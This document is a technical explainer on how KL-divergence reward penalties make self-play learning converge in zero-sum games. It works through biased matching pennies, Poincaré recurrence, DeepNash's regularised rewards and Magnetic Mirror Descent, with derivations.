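# KL-Penalised Rewards in Zero-Sum Games: Forcing Convergence, and the Equilibrium Shift That Follows

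## Zero-sum games and why self-play cycles

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess, Go and two-player poker are examples. Programs often learn such games by self-play, in which two copies of a learning algorithm play each other repeatedly and each shifts towards actions that have earned higher rewards. The goal is to reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. When the equilibrium requires randomising, as it does in poker, the standard learning rules tend to cycle around it without converging. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from each player's reward for deviating from a reference policy, measured by KL divergence. Learning then converges, but to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. Whether it is worth accepting this change depends on how persistent the cycling is without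 the penalty, and it is very persistent.

### A lopsided game of matching pennies

The simplest zero-sum games are matrix games, in which both players choose an action at the same time and a table gives the payoff. The example that recurs below comes from Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), who used it to plot learning paths in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. The table shows what the row player receives; the column player receives the negative.

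| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 1 | −1 |
| **Row plays 2** | −1 | 10 |

The row player wants the two choices to match and the column player wants them to differ, as in matching pennies, except that one match is worth ten times as much as the other.

A policy, also called a mixed strategy, is a probability distribution over actions. With two actions a single number describes it, so let x be the row player's probability of playing action 1 and y the column player's. The action value Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy. For the row player,

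Q₁(1) = y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1

Q₁(2) = −y + 10(1 − y) = 10 − 11y

The value V₁ of a pair of policies is the row player's expected payoff when both follow them, and V₂ = −V₁.

The row player randomises at equilibrium only if both actions have the same expected payoff, so 2y − 1 = 10 − 11y and y = 11/13. The same calculation for the column player gives x = 11/13, so both players choose action 1 with probability of about 0.846. The row player chooses action 2 only two times in thirteen, even though it can win 10. If it chose action 2 much more often, the column player would always respond with action 1, and the row player would lose 1 each time it chose action 2.

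At the equilibrium the row player earns 2 × 11/13 − 1 = 9/13, about 0.692. This number is the value of the game. It is the most that the row player can guarantee against any opponent and also the least to which the column player can hold the row player down; von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 established that these two quantities always coincide. A little algebra puts the whole game into one line:

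V₁(x, y) = 9/13 + 13 (x − 11/13)(y − 11/13)

This report mainly uses two measures of distance from equilibrium. The first is NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays fixed. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and is also called the duality gap, the total gap or the exploitability gap. If both players choose uniformly at random, the row player earns 2.25 on average and could earn 4.5 by always playing action 2. The column player loses 2.25 on average and could reduce that loss to zero by always playing action 1. NashConv is then 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5.

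The second is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between two distributions,

KL(p, q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

which is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order matters. Here the equilibrium policy π* goes first and the current policy π second, and the two players' divergences are added together. For the uniform pair each player contributes 0.264, for a sum of 0.528. The sum grows without limit as either player's probability on an action that the equilibrium uses falls to zero.

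NashConv measures loss of payoff, while KL measures distance between policies. For games whose equilibrium gives every action positive probability, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) note in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that NashConv is at most 2M√KL, where M is the largest absolute payoff and KL is the summed divergence. Driving the divergence to zero therefore drives NashConv to zero. The bound can be loose. For the uniform pair above, it gives 14.5, while the true NashConv is 4.5.

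### Follow the Regularised Leader

Suppose each player keeps a running score Z(a) for every action, the total over time of Q(a) against whatever the opponent was playing. Always choosing the action with the highest score would make behaviour jump abruptly. Follow the Regularised Leader smooths this out. At each moment the player adopts the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) Z(a) − h(π)

where h, the regulariser, is a convex function that favours spread-out policies. The usual choice is negative entropy, h(π) = Σₐ π(a) log π(a), and the maximising policy is then proportional to exp(Z(a)).

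Taking the logarithm of that policy and differentiating with respect to time gives the replicator dynamics:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [ Q(a) − V ]

An action's probability grows in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which its payoff exceeds the player's average. Biologists derived the same equation as a model of natural selection, with strategies in place of genotypes. Its step-by-step version, which multiplies each probability by exp(step size × Q(a)) and rescales, is called multiplicative weights.

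Follow the Regularised Leader works well for a single learner. A player's regret is the gap between the total payoff of the best fixed policy in hindsight and the total the player actually earned. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove that in continuous time, the method's average regret is at most a constant divided by t, no matter what the opponent does. The constant is the range of the regulariser, which for entropy is the logarithm of the number of actions. This bound does not guarantee that the policies themselves converge.

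### Why the path never arrives

In the running example the replicator equations reduce to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(13y − 11)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(11 − 13x)

Both players start at one half. The row player moves towards action 2 for the payoff of 10, while the column player moves towards action 1. Once y passes 11/13, action 2 is no longer better for the row player, and x starts to rise. Once x passes 11/13, action 2 becomes better for the column player, and y starts to fall. This makes action 2 attractive to the row player again, and the cycle repeats.

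The path is a true loop rather than a slow spiral inwards, because the KL divergence summed over the two players stays constant. The derivative of KL(π*, π) along the path is 13(x − 11/13)(y − 11/13) for the row player and the negative of that for the column player. A path that starts at the uniform pair keeps its initial sum of 0.528, so it never reaches the equilibrium, where the sum is zero.

Solving for the extremes of the loop shows that each player's probability of action 1 swings between about 0.349 and 0.998, and NashConv between roughly 0.3 and 6.2. Some points on the loop are worse than the uniform policies it started from.

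This does not depend on the particular payoffs. Under the replicator dynamics, the row player's divergence changes at the rate V₁(π₁, π₂) − V₁(π₁*, π₂), and the column player's at the rate V₂(π₁, π₂) − V₂(π₁, π₂*). Because the game is zero-sum, the first terms cancel when the two rates are added, leaving V₁(π₁, π₂*) − V₁(π₁*, π₂). If the equilibrium is interior, meaning it gives every action positive probability, then every action earns the same against it. Both remaining terms then equal the value of the game, so the sum of the two divergences stays constant.

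With more than two actions, the surfaces of constant divergence have more than one dimension, and a path need not close into a loop. Mertikopoulos and colleagues handle this case with an argument from dynamical systems theory, tracking differences between scores instead of probabilities. In the example, each player has one such difference, the log-odds log(x/(1 − x)) or log(y/(1 − y)), and these change at the rates 13y − 11 and 11 − 13x. Each player's rate depends only on the opponent's policy. This holds in any matrix game, because an action's payoff depends on what the opponent does and not on how often the player chooses that action. By Liouville's formula, the flow therefore preserves volume, so a small cloud of starting points may stretch and fold as it moves but keeps the same volume. The cloud cannot shrink to a point, so an interior equilibrium cannot attract nearby paths.

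Preserving volume does not by itself rule out convergence, because scores could run off to infinity while the policies settled on a deterministic choice. The constant divergence prevents this by keeping the score differences bounded. Poincaré proved in 1890 that a flow with both properties is recurrent. As *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) states the theorem, the path from almost every point comes back arbitrarily close to it, again and again. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the result holds for other regularisers, even when the two players use different ones, so tuning h changes the shape of the orbits without making them converge.

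If the equilibrium leaves some actions unused, learning discards them, and the policies approach the part of the policy space that contains the equilibria with the widest support. If that part is a single pair of deterministic policies, learning converges to it. Otherwise, the policies cycle among the remaining actions.

Continuous time flatters the method, if anything. With finite steps the divergence from an interior equilibrium does not even stay constant: Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, show that play moves away from the equilibrium, and Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, finds that any constant step size, however small, sends it to the boundary. In the running example a single step of size 0.1 from the uniform pair raises the summed divergence from 0.528 to 0.578.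 (Optimistic variants, which count the latest payoff twice, can avoid this by changing the update rule.)

Noise has a similar effect. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds random shocks to the payoffs in continuous time and proves that the expected divergence then grows to infinity. Each player comes arbitrarily close to a deterministic policy in finite time, and does so infinitely often. A program that learns from sampled games has both finite steps and noisy payoffs, so perfect cycling is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

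### The average converges and the policy does not

Although play in the example cycles, its time-average converges to equilibrium. The row player's log-odds change at the rate 13y − 11, so the average of 13y − 11 over a period of length T equals the total change in log-odds divided by T. The log-odds stay bounded on the loop, so this quotient goes to zero as T grows, and the average of y goes to its equilibrium value, 11/13. Over one complete loop the average is exactly 11/13, because the log-odds end where they began. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, prove that time-averages converge to equilibrium in any zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium.

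Researchers call this average-iterate convergence. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the policy in use at time T itself approaches equilibrium as T grows. Low regret alone guarantees average-iterate convergence. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) states that the NashConv of the average policies equals the players' summed regrets divided by T. By the regret bound above, when the running example starts at the uniform pair, the NashConv of the average policies at time t is at most 2 log 2 / t, or about 1.39/t. By t = 100 it is below 0.014, while the NashConv of the policies in play still swings between 0.3 and 6.2.

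In a small game, it works well to output the average policy and ignore the cycling. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, write that averaging is simple and requires little computation when the policy is a table of probabilities, but that there is no clear way to average policies held in neural networks. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights does not in general produce the average policy.

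The alternatives are to keep many old networks, or to train another network to imitate the whole history of play. Neural Fictitious Self-Play, an earlier method, does the second, and Perolat and colleagues point out that it maintains two data sets, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. Averaging also lowers the quality of the policy. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes that an average keeps the influence of early policies, which are often bad when learning starts from scratch.

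### Games with hidden information

Most games of interest have many moves, and some hide information from the players. A history is the complete record of a game so far, including chance events such as the deal. An information state s is what the player to move can observe, and it groups all the histories that player cannot tell apart. A behaviour policy π(a|s) gives a probability distribution over actions for each information state.

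Kuhn poker, a toy game in which each player gets one card from a three-card deck, has 12 information states. The version of Liar's Dice that Perolat and colleagues used in their experiments has 24,576.

The probability of reaching a history is the product of the probabilities of the moves that lead to it. It splits into a factor from the player's own moves and a factor from everyone else's, including chance. Suppose that in Kuhn poker the first player holds the queen and checks with probability c, and the second player holds the king and then bets with probability b. That deal has probability 1/6, so the history has reach probability bc/6. The first player's own reach probability is c, and that of the opponent and chance is b/6. The first player does not know whether the opponent has the king or the jack, so the information state "queen, checked, facing a bet" covers two histories, and the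 opponent's reach probability for it is the sum over both.

At each information state s, Follow the Regularised Leader weights the value Q(s, a) of each action a by the probability that the opponent's moves and chance lead to s, then adds the result to the action's score. Reach probabilities also matter for averaging, because the correct average at s must weight each past policy by the probability that the player's own moves under that policy would lead to s. If that probability is 0.9 for one policy and 0.1 for another, the first gets nine times the weight of the second.

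Perolat and colleagues extended the recurrence theorem to these games with a proof that parallels the one for matrix games. The rate at which scores change at information state s does not depend on the player's own policy at s, so the flow of score differences again preserves volume. The bounded quantity is again a sum of KL divergences, now over all information states, each weighted by the player's own reach probability under the equilibrium.

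Perolat and colleagues conclude that Follow the Regularised Leader cannot converge when their theorem's two conditions hold. The equilibrium must be fully mixed, meaning that it gives positive probability to every action at every information state, and the reward must not depend on the policy. Any ordinary game meets the second condition, because its payoffs depend only on the moves and the cards, not on the probabilities with which the players chose those moves.

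## Writing the penalty into the reward

To stop the cycling, the reward has to depend on the players' policies as well as on their moves. Perolat and colleagues achieve this by charging a player for each action according to how much likelier its current policy makes that action than a reference policy does. In a matrix game, player i's reward becomes

rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − η log( πᵢ(aᵢ) / μᵢ(aᵢ) ) + η log( π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) / μ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) )

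Here rᵢ is the original payoff, aᵢ is player i's action, and the subscript −i marks the opponent. The reference policy is μ, and η > 0 is the penalty strength. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to player i's reward.

Suppose η is 1 and a player chooses an action that has probability 0.8 under its policy and 0.5 under the reference. The log-ratio is log 1.6, or 0.47, so the player receives 0.47 less than the game's payoff and the opponent 0.47 more. If the player draws its other action, which has probability 0.2 under its policy and 0.5 under the reference, the log-ratio is −0.92, so the player receives 0.92 more and the opponent 0.92 less.

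Single draws can therefore pay the player, but the average cannot. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19, which is KL(π, μ). The same holds for any number of actions, because the average of the log-ratio under π is the definition of the KL divergence. Player i's value in the penalised game is

Vᵢ(π) − η KL(πᵢ, μᵢ) + η KL(π₋ᵢ, μ₋ᵢ)

Swapping the two players flips the sign of every term, so the two rewards still sum to zero on every draw and the penalised game is also zero-sum. Its value is strictly concave in a player's own policy and strictly convex in the opponent's, so it has exactly one equilibrium.

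A learning rule needs no modification to handle this reward. The derivative of −η KL(π, μ) with respect to π(a) is −η log(π(a)/μ(a)) − η. The final −η is the same for every action, so it cannot favour one over another. A program that adds −η log(π(a)/μ(a)) to the reward and treats the result as an ordinary reward therefore updates the policy in the same direction as one that differentiates the KL penalty exactly.

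At the original equilibrium of biased matching pennies, where both players choose action 1 with probability 11/13, the row player's two actions have the same expected reward. With a uniform reference and η = 1, the row player's penalty lowers its reward for action 1 by log(22/13) = 0.53 and raises its reward for action 2 by 1.18. Action 2 is now better by 1.70, so the row player shifts towards it, and the original strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

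### Choosing the reference

The simplest reference is the uniform policy. With n actions, KL(π, μ) is then log n minus the entropy of π, so the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomising. Holeček and Lisý (2026) make the same observation about a fixed uniform reference in *NashDreamer*, a system that learns a model of a game and trains inside that model.

The policy that maximises Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − η KL(π, μ) is proportional to μ(a) exp(Q(a)/η) for any reference policy μ. A small η makes the policy follow the payoffs closely, and a large η keeps it near μ. When μ is uniform, each player's action probabilities rise smoothly with payoff, and economists call the resulting equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium.

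The reference μ must give every action positive probability. If μ(a) is zero, the penalty is infinite for any policy that ever plays a. Neural networks usually produce their policies with a softmax, which never outputs an exact zero, so such a policy would always have an infinite penalty. A learner that could avoid the action entirely would in effect be playing a smaller game without that action.

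The reference can give an action a very small probability, though, and the policy can move a long way from it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) starts a matching pennies example from a reference of 0.999 on heads and 0.001 on tails, with η = 0.2. Learning settles with one player choosing tails with probability 0.104 and the other with 0.737. The penalty takes 0.2 × log(104), or 0.93, off the first player's reward each time it plays tails.

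### Does the opponent need the mirrored term?

In a matrix game, the mirrored term doesn't affect play. It depends on the opponent's action and policy, and player i's choice of action affects neither. The term therefore shifts all of player i's action values by the same amount, so the replicator dynamics follow the same path with or without it. Without the term, though, the two rewards sum to minus the penalties instead of to zero.

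In a game with several moves, a player's actions determine which states the opponent faces, and so which penalties the opponent incurs. Suppose player 1 can either stop and lose 0.7, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 either takes 1 from player 1 or takes nothing. With η = 1 and a uniform reference, player 2 takes the 1 with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731, because the penalty for always taking it would be too large.

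Without the mirrored term, player 1 loses an average of 0.731 by continuing, so stopping is better. With it, player 1 also receives player 2's penalty, which averages 0.111. This reduces the loss from continuing to 0.620 and makes continuing the better choice. Player 1's own penalty keeps it from always choosing the better action, so it continues with probability 0.492 without the mirrored term and 0.520 with it.

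The difference in this example is small, but dropping the term also means the game is no longer zero-sum, because each penalty now lowers one player's reward without raising the other's. Arguments that rely on the zero-sum property no longer apply directly.

### Games with several moves

For zero-sum games with hidden information, Perolat and colleagues apply the same formula turn by turn. When a player takes action a at information state s, that player's reward falls by η log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) and the opponent's rises by the same amount. If both players move at once, each player's reward includes both their own penalty term and the opponent's term.

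This plain version is easy to use with sampled games, because a program only has to look up two probabilities at each turn and adjust the rewards. DeepNash, the Stratego program introduced in the 2022 work, uses this version with η = 0.2. However, the penalty at a state applies only when play reaches that state. If the opponent rarely allows a state to arise, the penalty there has little stabilising effect, and the guaranteed speed of convergence falls.

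Perolat and colleagues also give a version for a wider class, the monotone games. To define it, take any two sets of policies, π and π′, and for each player compute

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ′) + Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ′)

This is the player's gain from using πᵢ instead of πᵢ′ when the others play π₋ᵢ, minus the gain from the same change when the others play π₋ᵢ′. A game is monotone if the sum of these quantities over all players is never positive.

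In a two-player zero-sum game, the sum is always zero. The class also contains many-player zero-sum games made up of pairwise contests, and games in which a player's own policy and the others' policies contribute separately to its payoff. Coordination games fall outside it. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 for choosing the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. If π has both on the left and π′ has both on the right, each driver contributes 2 and the sum is 4.

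In the monotone version, the player who moves at history h pays

( η / ρ₋ᵢ(h) ) log( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) )

where ρ₋ᵢ(h) is the opponents' and chance's share of the probability of reaching h. The opponents receive nothing. Since play reaches h with probability ρᵢ(h) ρ₋ᵢ(h), the division cancels the second factor. What remains is an expected penalty of η Σₕ ρᵢ(h) KL(π(·|s), μ(·|s)), summed over the histories at which player i moves, and this depends on player i's policy alone.

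A quantity that depends only on πᵢ appears in the expression above once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the penalised game is monotone whenever the original is. The mirrored term is irrelevant, as it is in a matrix game, because no player can affect another's penalty.

Dividing by the opponent-and-chance share can make the penalty very large. In Kuhn poker, suppose the second player holds the king and bets with probability one half after a check. The share for the first player's next decision is then 1/12, so a log-ratio of 0.47 becomes a penalty of 5.6 in a game where nobody can lose more than 2. Stratego games often last hundreds of moves, so the share becomes vanishingly small and the occasional sampled penalty enormous. The averages are still correct, but a program would need far too many games to estimate them.

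Dividing by the probability of the whole information state, which Perolat and colleagues also allow, helps somewhat. The share for "queen, checked, facing a bet" adds the case where the opponent holds the king to the case where they hold the jack, so it is at least as large as the share for either one. This also changes the weighting, because the history version counts the KL divergence at that information state twice, once for each hidden card, while the information-state version counts it once.

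In a long game, a uniform reference is also no longer equivalent to a plain entropy bonus of −η log π(a|s). The two differ by η log n at each turn, where n is the number of legal actions. This difference is constant in a matrix game but accumulates over many turns. A player choosing evenly between two actions incurs no penalty against a uniform reference, but receives 0.69η per move from the plain bonus. With the plain bonus, the player gains by prolonging the game if the opponent has fewer decisions to make.

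### Penalty in the reward or penalty in the loss

Many programs leave the rewards alone and put the penalty into the objective that the policy maximises at each information state:

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − η KL( π(·|s), μ(·|s) )

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives this objective alongside the reward formula. The two are equivalent if Q includes the penalties that both players will incur later in the game. If Q includes only the original payoffs, each decision accounts for its own penalty but ignores all later ones. This difference does not arise in a matrix game, which has no later decisions.

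A small change to the stopping game shows the difference. Suppose player 1 makes both decisions. It can stop and receive 0.7, or continue and then choose between receiving 1 and receiving nothing. With η = 1 and a uniform reference, player 1 chooses the 1 with probability 0.731 whether the penalty is in the loss or in the reward. If the penalty is only in the loss, continuing is worth 0.731, which is better than stopping. If the penalty is in the reward, the expected penalty of 0.111 at the second decision is subtracted, so continuing is worth 0.620 and stopping is better. A penalty in the reward makes a player avoid situations in which it will later want to depart from the reference.

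Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method behind DeepNash, puts the penalty in the reward. Magnetic Mirror Descent puts it in the policy update, along with a second penalty for moving away from the previous policy. As Holeček and Lisý point out, changing the reward preserves the zero-sum structure. When the penalty is in the update and the Q-values include only the original payoffs, there is no single penalised game whose value one player maximises and the other minimises.

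*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduced Magnetic Mirror Descent and identified its fixed point when both players apply it at every information state with a uniform reference. That point is an "agent" quantal response equilibrium, in which the policy at each information state is a smooth response to the action values there, as if a separate agent chose it. This generally differs from the quantal response equilibrium of the equivalent matrix game, in which a player picks a complete plan for the whole game in one move. Comparing the solutions of two programs therefore requires knowing where each one applies its penalty, even if both use the same η and reference.

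DeepNash also uses the per-state penalty, to reduce noise. A sampled game shows the result of only one action at each turn, but the program has π and μ for every legal action, so its estimate of Q includes the exact term −η log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) for each one. For the action it played, it removes the penalty from the sampled reward to avoid counting it twice. Later penalties still enter through the estimated value of the rest of the game, so the method remains a reward penalty.

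### Why a fixed bonus cannot stop the cycling

Adding terms to a reward is an old technique in reinforcement learning, where it goes by the name of reward shaping. Its usual purpose is to speed up learning without changing what the learner ends up doing, which is nearly the opposite of what the KL penalty is for. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to do this for a single learner. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and for each move from state s to state s′ add

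γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts future rewards. Along any path the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Every path from the starting state s₀ gains the same total, −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is zero wherever the game ends, so the ranking of policies does not change. They also proved a converse: any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment, unless one knows more about the environment.

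Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the argument to several learners. Potential-based shaping shifts a player's return by the same constant whatever anyone does, so an unprofitable deviation stays unprofitable and the Nash equilibria do not change. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves the converse for games with any number of players.

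Devlin and Kudenko tested the idea on a game in which two agents can take a safe reward of 9 or try to coordinate, earning 10 if their actions match and losing 10 if they do not. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate 72% of the time. A helpful potential raised this to 100%. A misleading one reduced it to zero, but the agents then settled on the safe reward, which is also an equilibrium. When they instead gave the agents a flat bonus for reaching certain states, including 30 for the mismatch, the agents learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

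Potential-based shaping does not change the learning path in a matrix game. The game has one state and then ends, so shaping adds the same constant to every action's reward. The replicator dynamics depend only on differences between the actions' rewards, so the players follow the same cycle as they would without shaping. The log-ratio penalty is not potential-based, since it can change the rewards of two actions by different amounts even when both lead to the same state.

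Giving different actions different bonuses is still not enough to make the players converge. Suppose the row player in biased matching pennies receives an extra 1 from the column player whenever it plays action 1. The column player's equilibrium probability of action 1 drops from 11/13 to 10/13, while the row player's stays at 11/13. The game is still zero-sum and has an interior equilibrium, so the recurrence theorem applies again and the players cycle around the new point. The same happens with any bonus that depends only on the moves, unless it is large enough to remove the need for randomising. It also happens if a program calculates the log-ratio once and stores it in the payoff table, so the log-ratio has to be recalculated as the policy changes.

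The equations of the running example show what recalculating it does. Let u and v be the row and column players' log-odds of action 1, and let the reference be uniform. Under the penalty they follow

du/dt = 13y − 11 − ηu

dv/dt = 11 − 13x − ηv

Without the penalty, each player's rate of change depended only on the opponent, so the flow preserved area. With the penalty, it also depends on the player's own log-odds, which are pulled back towards the reference, and the area of any small cloud of starting points shrinks in proportion to exp(−2ηt). This removes one of the two conditions for recurrence. With only two variables, the shrinking also rules out closed loops, because the flow would map the region inside a loop onto itself, leaving its area unchanged. In games with more actions, volumes also shrink, but a cloud could still collapse onto a loop, which has no volume. Ruling that out takes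 a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until play reaches a fixed point.

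## Why the penalised game makes learning converge

A suitable Lyapunov function is already at hand. Under the plain replicator dynamics, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policies, summed over the two players, never changed. In the penalised game the same quantity falls at every moment, provided it is measured from the shifted equilibrium. From here on, π* means the shifted equilibrium, and

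D = KL(π₁*, π₁) + KL(π₂*, π₂)

### The derivation for matrix games

Let qᵢ(a) be the expected original payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy. Dividing the replicator equation by πᵢ(a) gives the rate of change of the log-probability:

d log πᵢ(a)/dt = qᵢ(a) − η log( πᵢ(a)/μᵢ(a) ) − cᵢ

The number cᵢ collects the player's average reward and the mirrored penalty term, and it is the same for every action.

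Only the log πᵢ(a) inside D changes over time, so dD/dt is minus the sum of πᵢ*(a) × d log πᵢ(a)/dt over actions and players. The same sum weighted by πᵢ(a) instead of πᵢ*(a) is zero, because probabilities always add up to one. Adding it changes nothing and gives

dD/dt = Σᵢ Σₐ ( πᵢ(a) − πᵢ*(a) ) [ qᵢ(a) − η log( πᵢ(a)/μᵢ(a) ) ]

The constant cᵢ has dropped out, since the differences πᵢ(a) − πᵢ*(a) sum to zero.

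The next step uses the equilibrium condition. Let qᵢ*(a) be the payoff of action a against the opponent's equilibrium policy. At the shifted equilibrium, qᵢ*(a) − η log(πᵢ*(a)/μᵢ(a)) is the same for every action, so subtracting it inside the bracket also changes nothing:

dD/dt = Σᵢ Σₐ ( πᵢ(a) − πᵢ*(a) )( qᵢ(a) − qᵢ*(a) ) − η Σᵢ Σₐ ( πᵢ(a) − πᵢ*(a) ) log( πᵢ(a)/πᵢ*(a) )

The reference policy has disappeared. It determines where the equilibrium lies, but it has no effect on this formula for the speed of approach.

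The first double sum contains the payoffs. In biased matching pennies the row player's part of it is 13(x − x*)(y − y*), and the column player's part is −13(x − x*)(y − y*). In any zero-sum matrix game the two parts are equal and opposite in the same way, so they cancel. The second double sum splits into two KL divergences, one in each direction:

dD/dt = −η [ KL(π*, π) + KL(π, π*) ]

where each divergence is summed over both players. The first of them is D and the second is never negative, so dD/dt ≤ −ηD and

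D(t) ≤ D(0) exp(−ηt)

In the running example with a uniform reference and η = 1, the shifted equilibrium has x* ≈ 0.675 and y* ≈ 0.902. If play starts from the uniform pair, D falls from 0.436 at t = 0 to at most 0.003 by t = 5. In general, reducing D a hundredfold takes at most 4.6/η units of time. Close to the equilibrium the two divergences are almost equal, so D falls at a rate near 2η, about twice the rate given by the bound.

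When η = 0, the payoffs still cancel and the other terms vanish, so the derivative is zero. This is the conservation law behind the cycling. The equilibrium condition also may not hold for every action, because an equilibrium without the penalty can leave some actions unused, and those actions can have lower payoffs than the rest. With a positive η, the reward for an action grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so the shifted equilibrium always gives every action positive probability.

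The zero-sum property matters just as much. If the two drivers who each earn 1 for choosing the same side of the road are penalised towards a uniform reference, their payoff terms reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Choosing sides at random is still an equilibrium, but for η below one half it is unstable, and the drivers drift towards one side or the other.

In place of −η KL(π, π*), Perolat and colleagues have the change in each player's payoff when it plays its current policy instead of its equilibrium policy against the opponent's equilibrium policy. This change cannot be positive, and in the penalised matrix game it equals −η KL(π, π*). Their argument also covers regularisers other than entropy, with a more general divergence in place of D. The exponential rate requires entropy, however, because only then is the decreasing quantity the same KL divergence that the penalty produces.

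The two players can have different penalty strengths. With strengths η₁ and η₂, the same steps give a rate of at least the smaller of the two. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves exponential convergence for the wider class of networks in which each pair of players plays a matrix game and the payoffs sum to zero after rescaling. Each player has its own exploration rate, which corresponds to η with a uniform reference.

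### Games with several moves

For games with hidden information, D becomes the weighted sum over information states from the recurrence theorem, now measured from the shifted equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues prove that this sum also falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on which version of the penalty the players use.

The reach-weighted version divides the penalty by the opponents' and chance's share of the reach probability. With it, the rate is at least η, as in a matrix game. With the plain version, available in two-player zero-sum games, the rate is at least ηζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1.

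The difference arises because Follow the Regularised Leader weights the action values at information state s by ρ₋ᵢ(s), the opponent's and chance's reach probability. Dividing the penalty by ρ₋ᵢ(s) cancels this weight, so the pull towards the reference has its full strength η at every state. The plain penalty is not divided, so its pull is only ηρ₋ᵢ(s).

ζ is the smallest value of that factor, ρ₋ᵢ(s), over all information states and all policies whose D is no greater than at the start. The restriction on policies keeps ζ above zero. D never rises, and it would grow without bound if a policy's probability for some action approached zero, so the opponent can never reduce the probability of reaching a state to zero.

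In Kuhn poker, suppose the second player bets after a check only 1% of the time, whether holding the king or the jack. The first player's information state "queen, checked, facing a bet" then has ρ₋ᵢ(s) = 2 × 1/6 × 0.01, or about 0.0033. With η = 1, the pull is 300 times weaker than it would be at ρ₋ᵢ(s) = 1. If nothing else acted on it, a deviation in the log-odds would take about 208 units of time to halve, instead of 0.7.

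Such states still matter for NashConv. The second player rarely bets under its current policy, but a best response could bet every time, and the first player would then lose more from its mistakes in the state after a bet. A state that is rare only because chance seldom produces it matters less, since no opponent can make it more common.

In long games, the theorem still guarantees convergence, but at a rate too slow for any training run. For example, after the opponent has made a hundred moves, each with probability one half, ρ₋ᵢ(s) is about 10⁻³⁰. The reach-weighted penalty restores the rate, but it causes the enormous sampled penalties described earlier.

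### Finite steps and Magnetic Mirror Descent

Everything so far assumes continuous time, where any positive η is enough for convergence. A program takes finite steps, and each player responds to the opponent's policy from before the step. If the steps are too large, the policies can overshoot the equilibrium by more than the penalty pulls them back.

Magnetic Mirror Descent, the method of Sokota and colleagues, controls this with a second penalty, for moving away from the current policy. With τ for the step size, the new policy maximises

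Σₐ π(a) Qₜ(a) − η KL(π, μ) − (1/τ) KL(π, πₜ)

Here Qₜ contains only the original payoffs against the opponent's current policy. The maximising policy has a closed form:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [ πₜ(a) μ(a)^(ητ) exp(τQₜ(a)) ]^(1/(1+ητ))

In logarithms, this update is a weighted average of the current policy and the smoothed best response μ(a) exp(Qₜ(a)/η), with weight ητ/(1+ητ) on the latter. A policy that no longer changes must equal its own smoothed best response, so in a matrix game the fixed point is the shifted equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues also show that the update is the same as an ordinary multiplicative-weights step on the penalised rewards, with step size τ/(1+ητ), so in a matrix game Magnetic Mirror Descent and a penalty in the reward give the same algorithm.

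In the running example with a uniform reference, the row player's log-odds u follow the rule

uₜ₊₁ = ( uₜ + τ(13yₜ − 11) ) / (1 + ητ)

and the column player's log-odds follow the corresponding rule with 11 − 13xₜ. Without the penalty, a step of 0.1 from the uniform pair moved the players further from the original equilibrium. With η = 1, the same step size brings them closer to the shifted one, and D falls from 0.436 to 0.384.

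The convergence theorem requires τ ≤ η/M², where M is the largest absolute payoff. Under that condition, D shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ at each step, from any starting policies that give every action positive probability.

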